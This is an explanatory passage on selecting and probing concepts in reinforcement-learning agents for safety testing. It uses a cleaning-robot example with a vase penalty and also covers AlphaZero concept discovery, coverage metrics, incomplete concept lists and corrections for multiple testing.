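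Their example has four states in a ring. The agent can move left, stay or move right, and it earns 1 point per step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. It may use only one concept, either "even number" or "multiple of three". The paper's results match a discount factor of 0.9, which gives these action values:

| State | Left | Stay | Right | Even number? | Multiple of three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
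| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 | No | No |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | Yes | No |

"Even number" merges state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The states in each pair have identical action values, so the total difference is 0. "Multiple of three" merges states 1, 2 and 4. State 1 differs from each of the other two by 1.9 (10 − 8.1), for a total of 3.8. The method therefore picks "even number".

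With that concept, the agent stays in odd states and moves in even ones, earning an average of 9.5 over the four starting states. With "multiple of three", it has to take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. Its best choice is to move in all three, but this takes it out of state 1, where it should stay, and its average falls to 9.1.

Finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. In practice, the researchers sample states from a trained agent's runs, and an optimisation program finished in under ten minutes in every environment. They compared the method with choosing concepts at random and with two simple ranking rules, allowing each to pick a quarter of the candidates. With perfectly accurate concept labels, the resulting agents did better than the best alternative in four of five environments:

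| Environment | Improvement in normalised reward over the best alternative |
|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 159% |
| Glucose (choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient) | 44% |
| MiniGrid (fetching a key and opening a door) | 28% |
| Boxing | 5% |
| Pong | Worse |

When networks had to predict the concepts from images, either the method or a variant that allows for prediction errors performed best or close to best in all four environments tested.

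The researchers also tried the method on photographs of birds. Earlier work had used 112 concepts, selected by hand from 312, and the method chose the same 112. But a simple rule that picks the concepts that vary most also chose these 112, so this result provides little evidence about the value of decision relevance.

### From building a policy to probing one

A tester who uses this method to choose concepts for probing has to change it in several ways.

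The method drops redundant concepts, so a concept it leaves out may still matter for safety. In MiniGrid, it chose 11 of 44 candidates on average. These typically included the concepts for an obstacle to the left of the agent and above it, but not those for an obstacle to the right or below. That makes sense for a policy, which may be able to infer the other obstacles from the agent's position, but it doesn't mean that an obstacle to the right is harmless. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height, so the method could keep either and lose little. Testers should therefore score each concept separately, by the Q-distances between states that differ in that concept.

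The choice of reward matters even more. The table compares three states of the cleaning robot. In A, the robot is on the second square of a room without a vase. In B, it is on the same square with a vase directly ahead. In C, it is on the fourth square of a room without a vase, next to the dirt. For each state, the table gives the values of moving left, moving up or down, and moving right, first with the original reward and then with a 20-point penalty for breaking the vase.

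| State | Vase ahead? | Dirt ahead? | Original reward | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 5, 5, 7 | 5, 5, 7 |
| B | Yes | No | 5, 5, 7 | 3, 5, −13 |
| C | No | Yes | 7, 7, 9 | 7, 7, 9 |

If the method may choose one concept, it compares the cost of each:

| Chosen concept | States it merges | Cost, original reward | Cost with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt ahead | A and B | 0 | 20 |
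| Vase ahead | A and C | 2 | 2 |

With the original reward, the method chooses "dirt ahead" and ranks the vase last. That choice is right for an agent that only has to collect points, but wrong for a safety test. Adding the penalty makes the method choose "vase ahead" instead.

Comparing the two rankings is more informative than using either alone. The vase makes a difference of 20 points when the reward includes the harm and none when it doesn't, so an agent trained on the original reward had no incentive to learn a distinction that matters a great deal to people. A wall would matter under both rewards, so the agent has probably learned to represent walls.

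To get the second set of values, testers can train another value network in the simulator on the reward that includes the harm. The network doesn't have to be perfect. Raman and colleagues prove that if every estimated action value is within δ of the true one, the largest Q-distance between merged states is at most 4δ above the minimum. The proof covers a stricter version of the method that separates the most different pairs first. If δ is half a point, the extra error is at most 2 points, which is small compared with a 20-point vase.

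Someone still has to include the harm in the reward, but recording harm is often easier than naming its cause. If testers subtract the repair bill for anything the robot damages, "vase ahead" will rise in the ranking even if nobody had singled out vases, as long as it is among the candidates. Testers also need states in which the harm can occur. If vases appear on one day in a thousand, a sample of the agent's ordinary runs may contain none, so testers should add rooms with vases.

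### Features discovered without labels

Unsupervised methods look for structure in a network's activations without being given any concepts. Matrix factorisation, which the AlphaZero chess study also used, approximates a large table of activations as the product of two smaller ones. One records how active each of a few factors is in each state, and the other records which activations belong to each factor. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses another unsupervised method, training a sparse autoencoder on a game-playing agent and comparing the resulting features with human concepts, such as which shape the agent has selected. *Prism* (2026) sorts an agent's activations into clusters and trains a new policy that receives only the cluster's number. One of the agents it studies plays Go on a 7×7 board.

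*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* uses AlphaZero's search to find concepts behind its plans. For a given chess position, it compares the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with worse ones that the search considered. It then looks for a direction v in the activations such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that satisfy these conditions, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

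The researchers used each concept's direction to select example positions, then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on them to see whether it learned to choose the same moves as the final version on new examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only those that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games did.

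Four grandmasters tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. However, each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, no comparison group practised without seeing the solutions, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The results therefore suggest, but don't prove, that people can learn these concepts.

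The paper divides knowledge into what only people have, what only the machine has, and what both have. Its method searches for what only the machine has. A missing safety concept is something only people know, and no analysis of the agent's activations alone can identify it. If a layer has the same activations with and without a vase, every feature computed from that layer will be the same too. The method will return no vase feature, but it will also return no feature for the day of the week or the pattern on the ceiling, and its output won't show which of these missing features matters.

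Reversing the novelty test wouldn't help either. Both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's network, so the reversed test would only find things the network represents but rarely encounters in its own games.

### Comparing the features with a list

To find what is missing, testers have to compare the discovered features with a list from elsewhere. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, do this for sparse autoencoders trained on networks that predict chess and Othello moves. Their lists include 768 properties for chess pieces, one for each of 12 types of piece on each of 64 squares, and a set of strategic properties such as pins. For each property g in a list G, they find the feature that best predicts it and average the F1 scores:

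coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(feature, g)

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses the same measure for chess. Karvonen and colleagues designed the measure to evaluate autoencoders, and they warn that it depends on researchers' preconceptions because someone has to write the list of concepts.

For safety tests, the individual scores matter more than the average. Suppose the best features for the cleaning robot score 0.95 for "dirt ahead", 0.90 for "wall ahead" and 0.10 for "vase ahead". The coverage, which is the average score, is a moderate 0.65 and doesn't show that the vase is the only concept with a problem.

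A low score is a reason to train a probe, but it is not yet evidence that the concept is absent. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct typical activations, so it may have no feature for something that changes them only slightly and on rare days. A high score can be due to luck, because it is the best result across many features and several thresholds. Ahmed and colleagues guard against this by fixing their list of concepts before they look at any activations, and by keeping a feature's name only if it also fits new episodes.

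Testers could also find candidates by training a second robot with a penalty for damage, extracting its features, and looking for those with no counterpart in the original robot. These features may capture a distinction that nobody had thought to list, though a person would still have to work out what it means.

### When the list is incomplete

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe a way to detect that a list lacks a concept. A user asks why an agent didn't follow a different plan, and the system explains where that plan fails, using concepts that users have supplied. To do so, it looks for a condition that the failed action requires:

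1. It lists all the concepts that are false in the state where the action failed. Each is a possible missing condition.
2. It samples other states in which the same action succeeds.
3. If a concept is false in one of these states, the action doesn't require it, so the system removes it from the list.
4. If the list becomes empty, the system reports that its vocabulary is incomplete.

Suppose the cleaning robot moves forward and breaks a vase, which the testers count as a failure. Their list of concepts contains "lights on", "battery above half" and "no chair ahead". When the vase broke, the lights were off, the battery was low and there was no chair ahead, so the missing condition could be "lights on" or "battery above half". But the robot has also moved forward safely in the dark and with a low battery, which rules out both. No candidates remain, so the accident must have a cause that nobody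 has named. If someone adds "no vase ahead" to the list, it remains a candidate.

The signal concerns only the testers' vocabulary, so they still have to probe the robot's network. The absence of a signal doesn't prove that the list is complete. If the room had a red rug under every vase, "no red rug ahead" would remain a candidate and hide the real cause. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations based on users' own concepts can reinforce what users already believe. Their full method also allows for labelling errors by giving each candidate a probability instead of removing it after one counterexample. It identified the correct condition or cost in every test on the game Montezuma's Revenge and two variants of Sokoban.

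Asking several people also helps. Six students who played one Sokoban variant suggested 25 different concepts, and seven who played the other suggested 38. The researchers kept 18 from the first set and 32 from the second, based on how often the concepts occurred in the game. Safety testers shouldn't filter by frequency, because the concepts they need may be rare.

Testers can also check the action values for pairs of states that have the same labels for every candidate concept but very different values under the reward that includes harm. Raman and colleagues ignore such pairs because no choice of candidate concepts could separate them, but testers can ask what differs between the two states. This resembles using an oracle to find blind spots, except that it compares states that the testers' concepts don't distinguish, whether or not the agent distinguishes them.

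A newly named concept still needs examples. If a vase is ahead in one state in a thousand, finding 100 positive examples at random means labelling about 100,000 states. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work by asking the user how the new concept relates to a known one. In the paper's example, an agent can pick up a broken ladder only inside a storage area, so the system finds moments when the agent picks one up and asks the user about the states just before. It also asks about nearby states, because most concepts stay true for several steps.

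For the cleaning robot, the known concept could be "broken pieces on the floor". The states just before it becomes true would probably show a vase ahead of the robot. These examples would all come from accidents, so testers should add some in which the robot went around the vase.

### Defining the label

A tester can choose a narrow concept, such as "vase ahead", or a broad one, such as "fragile object ahead". A probe for a broad concept can score well even if it misses a whole type of object. If 80% of the fragile objects in the test are vases and the rest are drinking glasses, a probe that detects every vase and no glasses still finds 80% of the positive cases, so testers should report the result for each type of object. A probe for a narrow concept can fail even though the robot behaves safely. For example, the network may represent vases and chairs alike as "obstacle", in which case the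 probe can't tell them apart, but the robot avoids both. How narrow the concept should be depends on which objects the robot needs to treat differently. If it is allowed to push a chair gently but not a vase, the test should distinguish between them.

Some concepts, such as distance to a person, are matters of degree. A yes-or-no label with a limit of one metre treats 99 cm and 101 cm as opposites, so a network that represents distance well may still misclassify many states near the limit. A graded label avoids this, but an r² for the whole room may be high even if the probe is inaccurate at short distances, where errors are most dangerous. Testers can use several limits and report the result for each. Raman and colleagues divide most of their numerical features this way, and in the insulin environment they place some limits closer together near zero.

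People may also define the same concept differently. "Vase ahead" could mean that a vase is in the next square, that one is somewhere on the robot's planned route, or that the robot will hit one unless it turns. If two definitions agree in 95% of states, a probe that is 95% accurate for one might be detecting the other perfectly. Testers can tell the two apart only in the remaining 5% of states, so they should collect more of those. They should also write down all the definitions before looking at the results, and report every one they tried.

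The type of concept affects how many labels a probe needs. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* often found a direction for a type of chess piece from as few as ten labelled positions. Its directions for Stockfish's concepts were less reliable. In one layer, they satisfied the required inequality for 76% of new examples, compared with 99% for pieces.

### Correcting for many tests

Probing for ten concepts, each with two definitions, in two layers takes 40 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about two of them will seem to succeed by chance even if the network represents none of the concepts.

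The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false success at or below 5%, but it misses more real ones. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and misses fewer. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests that remain, and stops at the first one above its limit. The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* allows some false successes but keeps their expected share of all reported successes at or below 5%. It compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with 0.05i/m and accepts every p-value up to the last one within its limit.

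The p-values in this example with five tests are invented:

| Concept | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall ahead | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dirt ahead | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Chair ahead | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Cable ahead | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Vase ahead | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Successes | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

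The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. Probes of neighbouring layers are usually correlated. Testers can account for this correlation by shuffling the labels among whole episodes, in the same way for every concept and layer, and recording the highest accuracy any probe achieves on each shuffle. After a thousand shuffles, a probe trained on the unshuffled labels has to beat the recorded accuracy from 95% of them.

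All these corrections make it harder to declare a probe successful, so more probes fail. A tester who counted every failure as a missing concept would find more gaps just by running more tests. In the table, the same network's probe for "chair ahead" fails under Bonferroni but succeeds under Benjamini-Hochberg.

Claims that a concept is absent need their own correction for multiple testing. With 2,500 independent test states and a measured accuracy of 51%, the one-sided upper limit was 52.6% for a single equivalence test. The Bonferroni correction for 40 tests raises that limit to about 54.0%, and lowering it back to 52.6% would take about 8,400 states per test. It often takes less data to explore all 40 combinations on one set of episodes, choose the few that matter most, and test only those on new episodes.

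### A short list for the cleaning robot

Testers can rank concepts by multiplying the severity of the harm by the chance that the concept is missing, then considering how many hours the labelling would take. The numbers below are again invented. Severity runs from 0 to 100, and the hours include adding the object to the simulator and checking the labels.

| Concept | Severity | Chance it is missing | Expected harm | Hours to label | Expected harm per hour |
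|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person about to step into the path | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 40 | 1.75 |
| Person lying on the floor | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Vase ahead | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Cable ahead | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

How likely the robot is to have learned a concept depends on whether training gave it a reason to. Cables tangle its wheels and reduce its reward, so it has probably learned to recognise them. Vases never affect its reward, so it had less reason to learn to recognise them. The training rooms contained nobody lying on the floor, and the robot is unlikely to have learned by accident to predict a person's next step.

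The last column helps the testers decide what to do first. The vase takes an hour, so they might as well start there. With 25 hours in total, they could test for everything except the person about to step into the path, which has the highest expected harm. They shouldn't drop that concept just because it takes a long time to label. A behavioural test with a soft dummy on a rail might need only a few dozen trials to show whether the robot brakes in time. If it doesn't, the testers have a strong reason to spend the 40 hours on a probe.
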